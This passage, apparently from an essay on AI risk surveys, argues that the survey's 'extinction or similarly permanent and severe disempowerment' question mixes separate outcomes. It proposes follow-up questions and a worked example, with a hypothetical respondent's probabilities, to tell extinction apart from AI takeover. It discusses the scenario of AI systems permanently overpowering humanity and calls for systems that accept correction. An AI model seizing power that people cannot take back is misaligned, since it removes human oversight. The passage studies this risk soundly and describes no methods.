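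The guess is also hard to test. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to tie a prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, but points out that waiting isn't a satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die. Survival would also be only weak evidence against Hubinger's guess. Someone who gives extinction by September 2036 a 0% chance is certain of survival, and someone who gives it 10% puts survival at 90%, so survival would favour the first forecast over the second by a ratio of only ten to nine.

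### Whether the distinction matters

AI Impacts ignores the distinction for many purposes, and the case for doing so is strongest for a takeover. An AI system that could permanently overpower humanity could presumably also kill most or all of it. Whether people survived would depend on what the system did with its power, which humans could no longer influence. The useful precautions all come before a takeover and are the same whether or not people would survive it: building systems that accept correction, and not giving power to systems that might not. A government deciding how much to spend on these precautions doesn't need to know how Nadia divides her 5%.

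It also depends on how bad disempowerment is. Let *w* be its badness relative to extinction, so that *w* = 1 means equally bad. Nadia's total risk, measured in equivalents of extinction, is:

- E + *w* × D

The lower *w* is, the more it matters how she divides her answer. If *w* is 0.9, the total lies between 4.5% and 5%. If she thinks a comfortable life under machine rule is only a tenth as bad as extinction, *w* is 0.1 and the total lies between 0.5% and 5%. The survey's phrase "similarly permanent and severe" seems to imply a *w* close to 1. But respondents decide for themselves which futures meet that standard, and nobody has asked them how bad they think those futures would be.

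The argument from shared precautions also fails for dangers that don't involve a takeover. Companies that make DNA to order could make an engineered virus less likely by checking what their customers plan to build, but that wouldn't stop firms and governments from handing over their decisions to AI one at a time. A law that reserved certain decisions for people might slow the handover but would do nothing about the virus. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but didn't think seriously about whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the combined risk was exactly 5% still wouldn't know how much of it came from each danger.

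Failing to separate the outcomes also makes public debate worse. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that AI couldn't easily cause human extinction. Suppose this persuades Nadia that the chance of extinction is close to zero. If her 5% was all for extinction, she should now answer about 0%. If it was all for a takeover without deaths, she should still answer 5%, because such a takeover doesn't require the ability to kill everyone. Someone who knows the survey only from headlines about extinction would think the argument applied to the whole 5% in either case.

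### Questions that would separate the outcomes

A future survey could measure the severity distribution directly with a few extra questions. They would need outcomes that exclude one another, death tolls, a test of whether people can recover, a time limit, and the same respondents for every item. For example:

1. "What is the worst outcome that AI will cause within the next 100 years? Divide 100% between these five. If several apply, choose the one nearest the top."
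   - A: No humans are alive.
   - B: Humans are alive, but AI systems hold power that people cannot take back.
   - C: Humans are alive, but a few people use AI to hold power that everyone else cannot take back.
   - D: AI has caused a disaster that killed at least a million people within five years, but A, B and C do not apply.
   - E: None of these.
2. "Suppose B happens. How likely is it that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years? Answer the same question for C and D."
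3. "Suppose D happens. How likely is it that, fifty years later, people live at least as long and as well as they did before the disaster?"
4. "Answer question 1 again for the next ten years."
5. "If extinction scores 100 and no harm scores 0, how bad would B be? How bad would C be? You may go above 100."
6. The 100-year version of the ESPAI's direct question, with its wording unchanged.

The survey would also have to define "cannot take back", perhaps as meaning that people would fail even if nine in ten adults wanted to regain power and kept trying for fifty years. Respondents would still have to imagine the attempt, but they would all imagine the same one. Outcome C covers permanent human dictatorship separately, so respondents don't have to decide whether it counts as disempowerment of the species.

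Nadia would now give different answers under her three severity distributions, which look identical in the ESPAI. The table includes her 10% for the engineered virus and assumes that she expects all of these events within 100 years.

| Answer | All extinction | All disempowerment, no deaths | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: extinction | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| B: AI systems hold power for good | 0% | 5% | 4% |
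| C: a few people hold power for good | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D: survivable disaster | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| E: none of these | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Question 2: chance that B kills over 10% | – | 0% | 25% |
| Question 6: the ESPAI wording | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Question 5 would supply each respondent's *w*, so nobody else would have to choose it. The last question would help interpret the old answers as well as the new ones. If most people's answer to it matched A alone, earlier respondents were probably thinking of extinction. If it matched A plus B, they probably considered the whole phrase. If it was higher than A, B and C together, at least some of them were counting disasters that humanity survives.

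One weakness of the design is that someone with no idea who spreads 100% evenly over the five boxes would put 80% on a disaster or worse. To check for this effect, the team should give a random half of respondents a separate box for each outcome and compare the results. Respondents should also be able to answer "1 in X" if their probability is tiny. Another weakness is that the questions take time, and a whole ESPAI lasts about 15 minutes. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and the definition of "cannot take back" would need this testing most.

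Survey length doesn't limit AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of models makes new forecasts every week for many time limits and levels of harm. According to Harford, the levels run from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity, and the models put the chance that AI will cause the largest by 2050 below 5%. He sees an advantage in including the smaller losses, because people can observe them and they may indicate something about the larger ones. But a scale of deaths and money can't measure a takeover that causes neither deaths nor financial losses, and the models' forecasts can't show what researchers meant by their own answers of 5%.

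The order of the questions also affects whether the answers can be compared with those from 2023. People who have just divided 100% between outcomes A to E will read "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" more carefully than the 2023 respondents did. Half of the respondents should therefore get the old question first and be unable to change their answer later.
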